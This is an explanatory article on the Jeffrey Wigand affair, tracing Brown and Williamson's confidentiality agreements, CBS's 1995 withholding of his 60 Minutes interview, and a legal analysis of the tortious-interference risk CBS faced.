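# Jeffrey Wigand, 60 Minutes and legal threats against broadcasting company insiders

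## Who was Jeffrey Wigand, and what had he promised not to say?

Jeffrey Wigand, a former head of research at the tobacco company Brown and Williamson, had signed agreements to keep the company's affairs secret. In October 1995 the American television network CBS decided not to broadcast an interview he had recorded with its news programme *60 Minutes*. CBS's lawyers feared a suit for tortious interference with contract, the civil wrong of intentionally and improperly causing someone to break a contract with a third party.

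Brown and Williamson, of Louisville, Kentucky, was then the third-largest cigarette maker in the United States. It made Kool and Viceroy and belonged to the British conglomerate BAT Industries. Wigand was new to the tobacco industry. He had a doctorate in biochemistry and had spent about two decades at health-care companies, including Pfizer and a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, often in marketing. According to Brenner's (1996) *Vanity Fair* profile, *The Man Who Knew Too Much*, BAT's head of research told him that the group wanted a new cigarette to compete with Premier, a low-tar product from R.J. Reynolds. Wigand started in January 1989 as vice-president for research and development, on about $300,000 a year, with a staff of 243 and a budget of more than $30 million.

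The work on a safer cigarette that he had come to do soon shrank. Reynolds withdrew Premier within months because smokers disliked the taste. Wigand (2007) told Congress in *Testimony of Dr. Jeffrey Wigand Before the House Subcommittee on Workforce Protections* that after a meeting in New York in January 1990 the group moved all this work to a laboratory in Southampton, England. He stayed for three more years because, by his account, he had a mortgage, a large salary and a daughter whose medical condition called for good insurance, and he hoped to move back into health care.

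Brown and Williamson fired Wigand on 24 March 1993, about two months after announcing that Thomas Sandefur, the company president with whom he had often quarrelled, would become chief executive. Wigand attributes the firing to a dispute over a tobacco additive, but the company's lawyer later said it was for dishonesty and abusive behaviour towards colleagues. The personnel records don't fully support either account. In CBS 60 Minutes' *Jeffrey Wigand Ph.D* (1996), which finally aired the interview, correspondent Mike Wallace reported good appraisals for three years and poor ones in the fourth. Brenner found complaints about Wigand's "difficulty in communication" in evaluations after 1991, so some of the friction probably came before the quarrel over the additive. The company also gave him a letter praising his technical knowledge, though its lawyer said the two sides had negotiated the text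 and the company would say nothing more on his behalf.

### The agreements of 1993

Wigand left with severance pay and benefits, which employers often give in return for signing an agreement. By his account, he looked for a Kentucky lawyer who would oppose Brown and Williamson, found none, and negotiated for himself. He got two years of salary and health cover. The company also released him from a clause barring him from working for competitors, and agreed not to reduce the payments if he found another job.

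In return he signed a confidentiality pledge, according to *anatomy of a decision*, a chronology of the affair by the American public-television documentary series Frontline. The pledge was a nondisclosure agreement, a contract not to reveal specified information, whether or not it is true.

In September 1993 the company sued him for breaking his promise of secrecy and stopped both his salary and his family's health cover. The alleged breach was telling someone inside the company about the terms of his own pay, and it had nothing to do with cigarettes. Brenner writes that Wigand had complained about his severance to a friend at the company, who repeated the remarks to Wigand's former boss. Frontline also says he discussed his severance terms with a company executive, and Wigand told *60 Minutes* the same thing. But in his 2007 testimony to Congress he said he had told another employee his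 annual salary, and that the clause in question was a standard one in his original employment contract.

The suit ended in November 1993 with a second, stricter agreement, which Frontline calls a "nondisclosure settlement agreement". Brown and Williamson dropped its claim and restored Wigand's benefits, and he accepted a lifelong duty of silence. He complained to Congress that he had received no "further consideration", the legal term for something of value given in exchange for a promise. A court might well have disagreed, since giving up a disputed lawsuit ordinarily counts as consideration. But from Wigand's point of view, he had only got back what the company had already agreed to pay him.

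Wigand signed because he needed the health cover. His elder daughter with his second wife had spina bifida, a spinal defect present from birth, and needed expensive daily care. Most working-age Americans get medical insurance through an employer, and in 1993 insurers in most states could turn away an individual customer with an existing illness. About eighteen months of Wigand's severance remained. Brown and Williamson stopped the benefits when it filed the suit, so it could put pressure on him just by keeping the case going. Even if he was sure to win, he would have had to pay for his daughter's care until the case ended. Wigand later told Brenner that he would probably have found another job and gone away if the company had left him alone.

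### What the agreements forbade

The fullest official description of the terms is in *Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp. v. Wigand*, in which Chief Judge Simpson (1996), a federal judge in Louisville, had to decide which court should hear the suit the company brought against Wigand in November 1995. Simpson named four documents Wigand had signed, without giving their dates: a settlement agreement, a letter of agreement, a confidentiality agreement and an agreement he had made as an employee. The settlement agreement is presumably the November 1993 paper, and the employee agreement the 1988 contract. Simpson wrote that all four "purportedly" barred Wigand from possessing, distributing or discussing any documents or other information he had acquired as an employee or as a result of his employment. Simpson was summarising the company's case and did not rule on whether the terms were valid.

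That is much broader than a promise to protect trade secrets. It would cover not only a recipe but also a conversation in a corridor about whether smoking kills people. The company's public wording was milder. In the Seattle Times' *Tobacco Insider Interviewed* (1995), Brown and Williamson accuses him of breaking an agreement not to divulge "competitively sensitive" information. Brenner's reading is closer to the judge's. She describes the November agreement as so strict that Wigand could break it by discussing anything about the corporation.

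Wigand could still testify, but he told Congress that the November agreement stopped him from discussing the firm's internal workings unless a Brown and Williamson lawyer was present or had vetted his statements. At about the time he signed, the Justice Department served him with a civil investigative demand, a kind of federal subpoena, in an inquiry into cigarettes designed to start fewer fires. Frontline notes that the company knew of this demand when it settled with him. He answered the department's questions with a company lawyer in the room. When congressional staff approached him in early 1994, he told them they would have to subpoena him, and he reported the contacts to Brown and Williamson as the agreement required.

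So a legal demand could override the promise of silence, provided the company had notice and could send a lawyer. This condition seems to have affected Wigand's Justice Department testimony. He claims that he followed the advice of the company's legal department, and Brenner reports that he told the government that a safe cigarette was impossible and that he knew of no fraud by Brown and Williamson. His opponents later quoted this testimony against him. The exception did not cover an interview with a television producer, since no subpoena required it.

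For a while Wigand treated the promise as binding. In early 1994 he accepted about $12,000 from *60 Minutes* to interpret leaked papers from another company, Philip Morris, but refused to talk about his former employer. That April he received two anonymous calls threatening his daughters. He told CBS he did not know where the calls came from, but he stopped reporting to Brown and Williamson, and in May he began secretly advising the Food and Drug Administration under the code name "Research". After his severance ran out in March 1995, the company had no more payments to withhold, and its leverage was the prospect of suing a man who now earned about $30,000 a year as a schoolteacher.

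In June 1995, according to Frontline, Wigand's lawyer negotiated with CBS over an indemnity, a promise to pay Wigand's legal costs or damages, for any libel suit that might follow his appearance. Wigand also risked being sued for breaching his nondisclosure agreement, and truth, though a defence to libel, does not excuse such a breach.

Simpson's summary of the agreements mentions no nondisparagement clause, a contract term that forbids criticizing a company even without revealing secrets. Such a clause would have made little practical difference in Wigand's case, because he had learned nearly everything he had to say against Brown and Williamson by working there.

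### What he alleged, and what the company answered

In court, Brown and Williamson accused Wigand of revealing confidential information and trade secrets. Its lawyer Gordon Smith told reporters that Wigand's life appeared to be "a pattern of lies". These accusations are hard to reconcile if they refer to the same statements, but each could be true of different ones. Other evidence supports some of Wigand's allegations much better than others.

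Wigand's broadest claim was that the company's executives knew nicotine was addictive and saw themselves as being in the "nicotine delivery business". He said that the company used ammonia compounds to make smokers' lungs absorb nicotine faster, a practice known in the industry as "impact boosting", but he did not accuse it of adding nicotine to its cigarettes. Wallace told viewers that a company handbook for leaf blenders described the practice. CBS News' *'The Insider' Is Back* reported that years later, when Wigand testified in the federal government's racketeering case against the industry, the company's lawyer responded that studies had found the additives affected taste.

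There was also written evidence about addiction that did not come from Wigand. A paralegal named Merrell Williams had taken thousands of pages from a law firm that worked for Brown and Williamson. Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine who studied them, told *60 Minutes* that the company had known for thirty years that nicotine was addictive and that smoking caused cancer. Wigand says he saw these research reports only after he had left. His own evidence was what executives said to one another, which is weaker evidence about the science but more direct evidence of what they believed.

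Wigand's final quarrel was over coumarin, a sweet flavouring. Brown and Williamson had removed it from cigarettes but still used it in Sir Walter Raleigh pipe tobacco in 1992, when a federal toxicology report presented evidence that it caused cancer in rats and mice. Wigand says he asked Sandefur to remove it at once. By his account, Sandefur told him to look for a substitute but refused to remove it in the meantime because sales would suffer, and Wigand then put his objection in a memorandum. In the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Chief Lied, Scientist Says*, Smith maintained that the company had used coumarin "in a manner that was entirely safe for humans" and had since stopped. The danger to people who smoked the pipe tobacco remained in dispute, and Wigand had overstated it. He testified in 1995 that the company put rat poison in pipe tobacco, but later conceded under cross-examination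 that this was "technically misleading", since coumarin is a precursor of a substance used as rat poison.

He also accused the company's lawyers of altering scientific records. In September 1989 research chiefs from BAT companies met in Vancouver and discussed, among other things, how to make a less harmful cigarette. Wigand says that Kendrick Wells, a company lawyer who had not attended, cut the minutes down to a few pages and removed those discussions. According to Wigand, the reason was that calling one cigarette safer would mean admitting that the others were unsafe, and a smoker's lawyer could use that admission in court. Wells testified under oath that Raymond Pritchard, then chief executive, had assigned Wigand himself to produce the revised version. Wigand's figures have changed over the years (he has put the original minutes at roughly eighteen pages and at twelve), but the core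 of his story has stayed the same.

Wigand also alleged that Sandefur had told him to stop talking about a safer cigarette because it would expose the company to lawsuits over every other product it sold. Lawyers for Sandefur and the company called this and Wigand's other accounts of his conversations with Sandefur absolutely false. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*, Judge Gladys Kessler found in the racketeering case in 2006 that the defendants, including Brown and Williamson, had suppressed research, destroyed documents and manipulated nicotine to perpetuate addiction. She also found that the government had failed to prove that they deliberately chose not to market less hazardous cigarettes. The ruling therefore supports Wigand's general picture of the industry better than his claim about why the safer cigarette disappeared, and it cannot confirm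 what Sandefur said to him in private.

Wigand's gravest accusation, which he made to *60 Minutes* and company lawyers denied, was that Sandefur had perjured himself before Congress. In April 1994, as Wigand watched on television, Sandefur testified alongside the heads of six other tobacco companies and said under oath, "I believe that nicotine is not addictive." Because Sandefur had sworn only to a belief, scientific evidence that nicotine is addictive could not by itself prove perjury. A prosecutor would have needed evidence of what Sandefur thought. Wigand provided some when he testified that Sandefur himself had said many times that the company was in the nicotine delivery business.

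## How did CBS come to withhold the interview?

Lowell Bergman, the *60 Minutes* producer who persuaded Wigand to talk, met him in Louisville in February 1994. Bergman needed an expert to explain about a thousand pages of internal Philip Morris papers on fire-safe cigarettes, which someone had sent him anonymously. He was not looking for a story about Brown and Williamson. In PBS's *Lowell Bergman*, an interview recorded in November 1997, he said a public-interest campaigner had told him about Wigand around September 1993. For months, a woman answered Bergman's calls and said that Wigand was out or did not want to talk. Finally he called late at night, reached Wigand, and named the hotel lobby where he would be sitting the next morning. Bergman suspected that the tobacco industry might be using Wigand to find out what journalists knew, so he cleared the meeting with CBS's lawyers first.

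About a week later Bergman suggested that Wigand work for CBS as a consultant, and CBS's lawyers and business staff negotiated the terms. Wigand would write a report on the Philip Morris papers, check the script for accuracy, and testify that the programme had taken care if the company sued. Bergman called him "libel insurance". Wigand charged about $1,000 a day and received roughly $12,000 for this work. The programme aired on 27 March 1994, more than sixteen months before Wigand gave an interview about his own former employer.

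It isn't clear when Bergman learned of Wigand's nondisclosure agreement. Brenner writes that Wigand did not tell Bergman about it, but she also quotes Bergman acknowledging, after their first day together, that the severance agreement kept Wigand from discussing Brown and Williamson. In 1997 Bergman implied that he had known from the start and had not thought it his problem, since he often spoke to FBI agents who might be committing a crime by answering him. CBS had the text by the summer of 1995, when Wigand gave a copy of his settlement to Bergman's associate producer. Bergman responded that Wigand needed a lawyer.

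### The interview of 3 August

*60 Minutes* approved a story on Brown and Williamson in March 1995, when Wigand's severance ended, but Wigand hesitated until August. His wife, Lucretia, asked over dinner that March what they would do if someone sued them. Bergman could only say that anti-tobacco lawyers might represent them for free. In May the couple came to New York as guests of the programme, and Bergman realised that Wigand had not told Lucretia he meant to be interviewed.

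After the indemnity talks of June 1995, CBS agreed to protect Wigand against a libel suit over the broadcast. But according to Reason's *Tobacco Row* (1996), CBS refused his request for protection if Brown and Williamson sued him for breach of contract. The company had already brought one such suit, in 1993.

Bergman wanted the interview on tape quickly. The Justice Department was investigating the seven tobacco executives for possible perjury, and he thought prosecutors would tell Wigand to stay away from the press once he became a grand jury witness. Wigand was worried about losing his house in a breach-of-contract suit, and he told Bergman that his lawyer, Ephraim Margolin, wanted something in writing. Bergman wrote a note by hand promising that CBS would not broadcast the interview without Wigand's permission and that they would reconsider the matter on 3 September. Wallace interviewed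 Wigand and his wife on 3 August.

The note promised not to broadcast the interview without Wigand's permission, which gave him a veto in the ordinary sense. He had asked for that promise because he feared a lawsuit. Bergman later described the note as a courtesy that gave Wigand no veto, and Wallace thought it a harmless way to keep a source calm.

Neither man expected the interview to air soon. Bergman thought it would take months to check Wigand's claims, and he hoped to air the story in October or November, when Wigand was due to testify for ABC in its libel case with Philip Morris. ABC settled that case on 21 August. According to Frontline, 60 Minutes learned in July that Wigand was on ABC's witness list, while Bergman remembered this happening two weeks after the interview.

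### Kaden's decision

On 6 September, as Bergman was about to leave for London to interview BAT executives, CBS's lawyers summoned him to the company's headquarters, known as Black Rock, where he had never been in more than a decade at *60 Minutes*. These lawyers normally vetted his work, and he had kept them informed about Wigand since 1994. They reviewed his methods, took his notes and memos, and told him that Ellen Kaden, CBS's general counsel, feared a suit for tortious interference. Bergman had never heard the term. *‘60 Minutes’ v. CBS and Vice Versa* (Goodale, 1995) notes that Hewitt, the programme's executive producer, hadn't either. Frontline reports that the lawyers also passed on Kaden's order to halt the reporting, but Bergman recalled in 1997 that they told him to wait.

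On 12 September, Kaden explained her concern in person to Bergman, Wallace, Don Hewitt, Hewitt's deputy Phil Scheffler, and Eric Ober, the president of CBS News. Bergman brought a rough script built around the interview so that everyone would know what they were discussing. Kaden said CBS could be at "grave, grave risk" because Wigand had signed a confidentiality agreement.

Wallace described the lawyers' reasoning in American Masters' *Mike Wallace reflects on the 60 Minutes tobacco story controversy*, recorded in December 1997. They thought Brown and Williamson would sue in Kentucky, a tobacco state, and that CBS would probably lose there. Kaden believed the claim could reach $10 billion or $15 billion. The lawyers said that to appeal, CBS would first have to put up a bond of a tenth of that, or $1 billion to $1.5 billion. By this reasoning, a lawsuit was dangerous even if CBS could win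 on appeal.

In Frontline's *a talk with lowell bergman*, a 1999 interview, Bergman said that someone asked Kaden about FBI and CIA employees, who also sign secrecy agreements. She answered that reporters could keep talking to them. He understood the new rule to mean that only the secrets of large corporations were off limits. He also recalled hearing that there would have been no interference if Wigand had made everything up, presumably because inventions reveal no confidential information. Bergman concluded that the truer the story, the greater the damages.

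He had expected Wallace to put up a fight at the meeting. By his account, Wallace asked whether the pending sale of CBS was a factor, Kaden said it wasn't, and the discussion moved on. Hewitt did not press the point either. The group discussed less risky ways to air the story, and Kaden said she would ask an outside lawyer for a second opinion.

Bergman had to cancel his London trip, but a CBS lawyer allowed him to stop in Louisville and question Wigand further. On 15 September, another CBS lawyer, Jonathan Sternberg, telephoned while Bergman was at Wigand's house and told him to leave at once. Bergman says he agreed to stop discussing Brown and Williamson but stayed for dinner, without telling Wigand what was going on. CBS then ordered him to have no more contact with Wigand and to do nothing that might reveal to Brown and Williamson that the network knew Wigand. Bergman later explained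 that if CBS had already committed the wrong by getting Wigand to talk, any publicity would invite a lawsuit. The order also prevented him from checking Wigand's allegations with Wigand.

While they waited for the outside opinion, Bergman edited the material into a rough film to show his superiors the story they might kill. He screened it for Hewitt, Wallace and Ober on a Monday, probably 2 October, and Hewitt jumped up shouting "Pulitzer Prize".

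On 2 October Kaden gave her final decision against running the interview. She reported that the outside lawyer, P. Cameron DeVore, generally agreed that a suit was a serious possibility. Brenner writes that Kaden refused to show Wallace any of DeVore's memos, so he had to rely on her account of them. Shepard (1996) notes in *Fighting Back* that DeVore had represented CBS against Brown and Williamson before, in the unsuccessful appeal of a libel case that cost the network $3 million.

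Bergman called Ober the next morning to ask what the company's position was, because Ober had said nothing at the meetings. Ober answered that the corporation "would not risk its assets on this story". Scheffler told Bergman to stop all work on it. About a week later Bergman wrote a memo asking whether the newsroom now had to avoid anyone with a confidentiality agreement, and got only an informal reply that this was a special case. Bergman could not bring himself to tell Wigand, so Wallace phoned Wigand instead.

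Brown and Williamson had not sued CBS, and as far as Bergman knew it had not contacted the network about the story. Reporters in November also found no threat from the company. The interview was not ready to broadcast. Shepard reports that Bergman wanted at least another month, and perhaps two, to look for witnesses and documents. Kaden had stopped the investigation before anyone could say how much of the story would hold up. Wallace said in 1997 that they'd had the story "cold" and that the programme's lawyers had vetted it carefully. This is hard to reconcile with Bergman's recollection that he was still asking for time to check it when CBS lifted the ban in January 1996.

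Wallace sought an opinion of his own from Lou Dobbs, a business journalist at CNN. By Wallace's account, Dobbs called back within a day to say that CNN's lawyers would be happy to air the interview, and Hewitt was furious that Wallace had told a competitor. But Wallace had given Dobbs only the bare outlines, and later said he had not known about the libel indemnity himself, so CNN's lawyers were probably answering an easier question than the one Kaden faced.

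Frontline dates the decision to October, but several accounts put it later. Shepard puts Kaden's order in early November, and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *Quashing 60 Minutes tobacco subpoenas upheld* puts it in the middle of that month. The most likely explanation is that CBS had told those involved to keep quiet, so outsiders dated the decision from when the news came out. Frontline may have got its date from Bergman, who worked with the series on tobacco, so his own accounts don't independently confirm it. Still, the date fits what Hewitt said in public in October. Wallace spoke of six to eight weeks of argument with the lawyers, which would have run from early September into the second half of October or beyond, so the staff may have kept arguing after Kaden ruled.

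### The substitute programme

Hewitt alluded to the decision at the National Press Club in Washington on 17 October. He said that *60 Minutes* had a solid story and that no libel suit over it could succeed, but that the programme faced "a $15 billion gun pointed at your head". He spoke as though the decision had not yet been made, saying that the programme "may opt to get out of the line of fire".

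The next day the Wall Street Journal ran a front-page report on the industry's use of ammonia compounds. Wigand had guided the reporters, although they did not name him. Until October, Bergman had been telling Wigand to turn other journalists away. In *Not just blowing smoke*, a 1999 interview in Salon, Bergman says that once CBS had dropped the story, he told Wigand he might as well talk to them. He also says that Wallace and Hewitt had no intention of making the decision public until they realised that the substance of the story was coming out elsewhere, and that Hewitt started planning a version without the interview only after that.

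Bergman at first refused to write it. After Scheffler tried and failed, Bergman returned to the job, partly because he hoped Wigand would soon testify in court, which would make the full interview usable. On the Monday before the broadcast, after a heated meeting, Wallace, Hewitt and Ober agreed to remove a passage about what CBS executives stood to gain from the company's sale. Bergman called this the last straw. He later confirmed that he had leaked the story of the withheld interview to the New York Times, which published it on 9 November.

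The three men have described their own conduct differently. Hewitt accepted the lawyers' judgement. Brenner reports that Hewitt told the staff the issue did not concern the First Amendment, which protects free speech and the press, and that several of them strongly disagreed. Wallace then burst in and wrongly accused Hewitt of saying they should never have pursued the story. Hewitt threatened to quit and stormed out. Colleagues called his attempt to satisfy both management and the journalists "the Hewitt straddle". Hewitt later said he would have needed an armed guerrilla group to seize the transmitters.

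According to Wallace, he and Bergman opposed the decision, while Hewitt took the company's side because he was unsure of the evidence and Ober had influenced him. Wallace said he thought seriously about resigning but stayed because the interview would never have aired if he had left. Bergman remembers Wallace making it clear from the beginning that he would not resign, which left them with nothing to bargain with. Bergman had wanted both men to threaten to go public. He did not resign in protest that autumn either, because Wigand was still his confidential source and a public row might have exposed him.

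Wallace's and Hewitt's statements to reporters at the time support parts of each account. *‘60 Minutes’ Revises Piece Because Of Cbs’ Legal Concerns*, an Associated Press story in The Spokesman-Review, relayed the Times's report that both men supported the decision. But on the day that report appeared, Wallace told the Washington Post that he strongly disagreed with the lawyers. "We argued with the attorneys, and we lost," he said, according to the Roanoke Times' *Spiked Story Stirs Tobacco Row* (1995), which carried the Post's article. Hewitt told the Post that he agreed with the lawyers. In *'60 Minutes' won't run tobacco interview* (1995), another Associated Press story, published in The Michigan Daily, Hewitt called the substitute "a better story". Wallace has since called his own acquiescence a 48-hour mistake.

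The substitute, which aired on Sunday 12 November, was about how far tobacco companies went to keep their documents secret. It covered Brown and Williamson's court order against a man who knew about its operations, and Glantz (2025), in *This is not the first time a sale of CBS caused problems*, recalls that he discussed the company's leaked papers at length. Bergman said the lawyers had removed the part of the story that was not already on the public record.

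Wigand appeared only as an anonymous voice. According to the Los Angeles Times' *‘60 Minutes’ Strikes a Match but Blows It Out*, the company's name was bleeped out when Wallace asked whether Wigand's confidentiality agreement was still in force. Wigand said it was. Asked whether the company would sue him for appearing, he replied, "I would bet on it."

Wallace told viewers that CBS management had forbidden *60 Minutes* to broadcast an interview with a former tobacco executive, or even to identify the man or his company. He said the man had agreed not to discuss anything he had learned there, and that CBS might face a multibillion-dollar suit just for airing the interview. He warned that news organisations could be sued for seeking information from such insiders, whether or not their reports were true. In a closing personal note, he said that the staff were "dismayed" at management for giving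 in to "perceived threats of legal action", and that they had lost "only to some degree". The next evening, on the interview programme *Charlie Rose*, he said that CBS had been "simply dead wrong".

### What Wallace left out

On 16 November the Wall Street Journal reported that Wallace had not told viewers about the consulting payment, the limited indemnity or Bergman's promise of consent. Some media lawyers told Shepard that the payment and the indemnity could look like an inducement, and that Kaden's caution now seemed easier to understand.

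Wallace said he had not known about the indemnity but called such arrangements "standard operating procedure". Lawyers for the Washington Post and the New York Times said their papers had never agreed to one, while an ABC spokesman said his network had done something similar in rare cases. The Spokesman-Review reported that Ober defended the other two arrangements in a memo to the staff, writing that the fee was for an unrelated story and that promising a source not to broadcast an interview involved "no journalistic compromise".

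*60 Minutes* had promised Wigand that it would not broadcast the interview without his consent. The Los Angeles Times' *Warning* reports Wigand's lawyer as saying that Wigand never gave permission, and Bergman as saying that he had not yet asked for it because the story was unfinished. So even if Kaden had approved the interview in October, *60 Minutes* would still have had to get Wigand's agreement or break its promise. Viewers who heard Wallace on 12 November would reasonably have thought that only CBS's management was preventing the broadcast.

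The omissions also embarrassed Morley Safer, a *60 Minutes* correspondent who had joined Wallace on *Charlie Rose* and assured viewers that CBS had not paid the source to talk. Safer circulated a statement accusing Wallace and Bergman of deceiving him. Wallace replied that he had invited Safer along on his way out of the office and would hardly have done so if he had meant to humiliate him. Bergman complained that Safer had denounced him without calling to check the facts. Wallace and Safer soon agreed to make up, and CBS told the staff to stop discussing the matter in public.

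On 17 November the New York Daily News named Wigand and published his main allegations, using a draft transcript that someone had taken from CBS News. Nobody has established who leaked it. Wigand blamed Wallace and Hewitt, Wallace said he was mystified by the charge, and Kaden blamed the programme. Ober apologised and promised Wigand "full indemnification", which CBS had refused him before the interview.

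Reports from that week also disagree about how much anonymity Wigand had expected. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Warns CBS Over Story's Publication* (1995) cites sources who said *60 Minutes* had never planned to show his face or name him. Bergman maintains he spent a year and a half persuading Wigand to speak openly on camera. The sources may have been thinking of the substitute programme, in which Wigand was anonymous.

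Brown and Williamson's general counsel, F. Anthony Burke, wrote to Kaden at CBS the same day, saying that the company would hold the network responsible for any libel in the transcript. He accused CBS of leaking the interview to the Daily News after "properly" declining to air it, and called the publication a malicious interference with the company's contractual rights. No earlier threat to CBS over the interview is known.

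## Could Brown and Williamson have won a lawsuit against CBS?

Brown and Williamson never sued CBS, so no court decided whether Kaden's fear was justified. The claim she had in mind was old, but hardly anyone had tried it on its own against a news organisation. Chasteen (1998), in *In Search of a Smoking Gun*, a law-journal article on the Wigand affair, traces it to the English case of *Lumley v. Gye* (1853). Before that case, an outsider who caused a breach of contract was generally liable only if he had used violence, fraud or some other independent wrong. Gye, who ran a theatre, had only persuaded a singer under contract to Lumley's theatre to sing for him instead, but the court held that Lumley could sue him.

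Most suits of this kind still concern a business that has lured away a competitor's supplier or customer. Some legal scholars dislike the tort even in these cases. A person is usually free to break a contract if he pays damages, yet anyone who talks him into breaking it commits a civil wrong. The law professor Russell Weintraub, quoted in *Contract Breacher as Wrongdoer* (1999), called this a "counterintuitive and inefficient monstrosity".

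### What the company would have had to show

Many American courts take their definition of tortious interference from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Section 766 makes a person liable for "intentionally and improperly" interfering with a contract between two others by inducing or otherwise causing one of them not to perform it. The claim therefore has five parts: a contract in force, the defendant's knowledge of it, inducement, impropriety, and a financial loss from the breach.

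Brown and Williamson could easily have shown that Wigand had a contract. According to Chasteen, it would not have needed to show that a court would enforce the agreement against Wigand. In theory, the First Amendment could have protected Wigand from liability while CBS remained liable for persuading him to break the agreement.

Knowledge was just as easy to prove. Michael McMenamin, a libel lawyer writing in Reason, thought ignorance was the best defence a news organisation could have, since nobody can induce the breach of a contract he doesn't know about. He advised journalists not to ask their sources about such agreements. CBS could not claim ignorance, because it had a copy of Wigand's settlement by the summer of 1995. It also could not have denied intent by saying that it wanted only a story. A defendant who knows that a breach is substantially certain to follow has the necessary intent,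 and Wigand could not describe Brown and Williamson's internal affairs on camera without breaking his promise.

Inducement was more open to argument. Persuasion alone can count as inducement, but merely accepting an offer does not, even if the person accepting it knows that it conflicts with a contract. CBS might have been safe if Wigand had volunteered his story, but Bergman telephoned him for months before they met, and says he spent a year and a half persuading him to speak openly. CBS could have answered that Wigand had been secretly advising the Food and Drug Administration since May 1994 and had made up his own mind to talk. A jury might have believed either version. Chasteen disliked the distinction between persuading a source and accepting an offer, because it would protect journalists only when they waited for information to arrive.

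*LibelLetter* (1995), the Libel Defense Resource Center's newsletter for media lawyers, made a different argument for CBS. The Restatement permitted ordinary advertising and soliciting of customers even when the advertiser knew a customer already had a contract, and *LibelLetter* argued that ordinary questions to a source should be permissible too.

Truth would not have protected CBS against a suit for interference, because Brown and Williamson would have complained that CBS got Wigand to break his promise to keep true information secret. Truth is a defense in a libel suit because the complaint there is that a false statement has damaged the company's reputation.

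### Was the interference improper?

In court, the two sides would have argued mostly about impropriety. Section 767 lists seven factors for a court to weigh, and a standard textbook, *Prosser and Keeton on Torts*, described them as "not a list that would inspire one to predict an outcome". Goodale, who headed the media practice at the New York law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, applied the list to CBS in his December 1995 column. He assumed that Wigand's information was true and included no trade secrets, that CBS had paid him as a consultant, and that its indemnity covered only libel claims. On those assumptions, he thought the case was a "slam dunk" for *60 Minutes*.

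According to the Restatement, the nature of the defendant's conduct matters most, and Goodale was least confident about this factor. He wrote that a fee for the Brown and Williamson interview might have weighed heavily against CBS, but the $12,000 had paid for work on an earlier story and was at worst a slight disadvantage. He doubted that the libel indemnity counted against CBS at all, because it protected Wigand only if he told the truth. A lawyer for Brown and Williamson would have described the same facts less favorably. Martin London, who had represented the company in an earlier case against CBS, told Shepard that the network had given Wigand "lots of things". The company could have presented the fee as the start of a long effort to win Wigand over, since Bergman got to know him through the consulting work.

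CBS had a much better case on motive. It wanted to inform the public, and Goodale thought that even wanting to sell advertising would not have hurt its case much, because that is different from wanting to damage Brown and Williamson.

The next factor is the interests of the company whose contract was broken. Goodale gave no weight to Brown and Williamson's interest in hiding truthful information of public importance. That judgment depends heavily on his assumption about trade secrets. Wigand's charges about coumarin, the Vancouver minutes and Sandefur's testimony revealed no manufacturing secrets, but details of how the company used ammonia compounds might have. If so, the company had a legitimate interest in keeping at least part of the interview confidential. Chasteen pointed out that, under the Restatement, inducing a breach can also be excused when honoring the contract would let the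 company maintain "a condition that shocks the public conscience". He thought a court could apply this to an agreement that concealed dangers to health.

The court would also have considered the interests CBS was trying to advance. The Restatement of Torts gives the example of someone who interferes with a contract because he believes a business is polluting a stream. The court then asks whether the practice really exists, whether the defendant reasonably believes it is harmful, and whether he is acting in good faith and by acceptable means. So although truth is not a defence in itself, it would have been relevant here, and the better CBS had checked Wigand's story, the stronger its position would have been. When Kaden stopped Bergman's reporting, she also stopped the work most likely to help CBS on this point.

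Society's interest in CBS's freedom to report also favored CBS, since the story concerned the health of millions of smokers. The relations between the parties helped CBS too, because the tort developed largely to deal with unfair competition and CBS did not compete with Brown and Williamson.

The remaining question is how directly CBS's conduct led to the breach. Goodale thought that Wigand had been eager to speak and might have broken his agreement anyway. This is the least convincing part of his analysis. Wigand refused to discuss Brown and Williamson when CBS hired him in 1994, and he hesitated for months in 1995 before his interview with Wallace. His work for the Food and Drug Administration shows that he would break his silence in private, but not that he would do so on national television.

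Overall, the factors favour CBS, but less overwhelmingly than Goodale believed. He applied New York law, while CBS's lawyers expected a suit in Kentucky. He also wrote that the plaintiff has to prove impropriety in most cases. Harvey Perlman, a law professor quoted by the Libel Defense Resource Center, had described the opposite as the general rule in 1982. Under that rule, once the company had shown that CBS intentionally disrupted the contract, CBS would have had to justify itself. Who bears the burden of proof could decide a close case.

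### The indemnity Wigand asked for

Goodale correctly assumed that CBS had agreed to cover only a libel suit, but Wigand's lawyer had wanted more. Kovner, a First Amendment lawyer who had discussed the affair with Wallace and Safer on *Charlie Rose*, traced the whole legal problem to that request in Frontline's interview *Victor Kovner*. He said Wigand's lawyer had asked CBS to protect Wigand against any liability for breaking his promise of confidentiality.

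A libel indemnity covers the cost of defending what a source says, and a truthful source ought to win that case anyway. He would still have to pay any damages for breaking his contract. Wigand earned about $30,000 a year and was afraid of losing his house. If CBS had promised to pay whatever Brown and Williamson won from him for breach of contract, it would have removed his main reason for keeping quiet.

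A court could easily have seen such a promise as paying for the breach. The Restatement gives a similar arrangement as an example of possible interference, a special deal in which someone breaks a contract and the defendant covers his losses. Kovner thought that the indemnity Wigand's lawyer wanted "might well constitute tortious interference". He said CBS would have had a serious First Amendment defence, but he did not know whether it would have succeeded. He was much more certain that a journalist may lawfully simply ask a source to talk, even knowing that the source has promised not to, and he said no court had ever upheld a claim based on such a request.

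CBS had refused the wider indemnity before the interview, so the promise that would have helped Brown and Williamson most did not exist when Kaden stopped the story. The case against CBS was therefore weaker than a quick summary of the affair suggests, which supports Goodale's conclusion.

The request still left CBS in a difficult position because Bergman had promised not to broadcast the interview without Wigand's consent. If Wigand would consent only in return for protection against a contract suit, CBS could get his permission only by promising that protection, which would strengthen Brown and Williamson's claim against it. If CBS broadcast the interview without his permission, it would break its promise to him, and the Libel Defense Resource Center noted that he might then have had his own contract claim. Ober finally promised full indemnity on 17 November, after the Daily News had printed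 the transcript. That promise could not have induced an interview recorded in August, although Brown and Williamson might have argued that it encouraged Wigand to reveal more.

Kovner agreed with CBS's decision to refuse the indemnity and thought the network then had to wait for Wigand's consent. He had told Shepard in November 1995 that CBS's decision to pull the interview was "not surprising". But he saw no legal basis for telling Bergman to stop his research, calling such an instruction an "extreme overreaction". He thought CBS had a duty to keep investigating while it waited.

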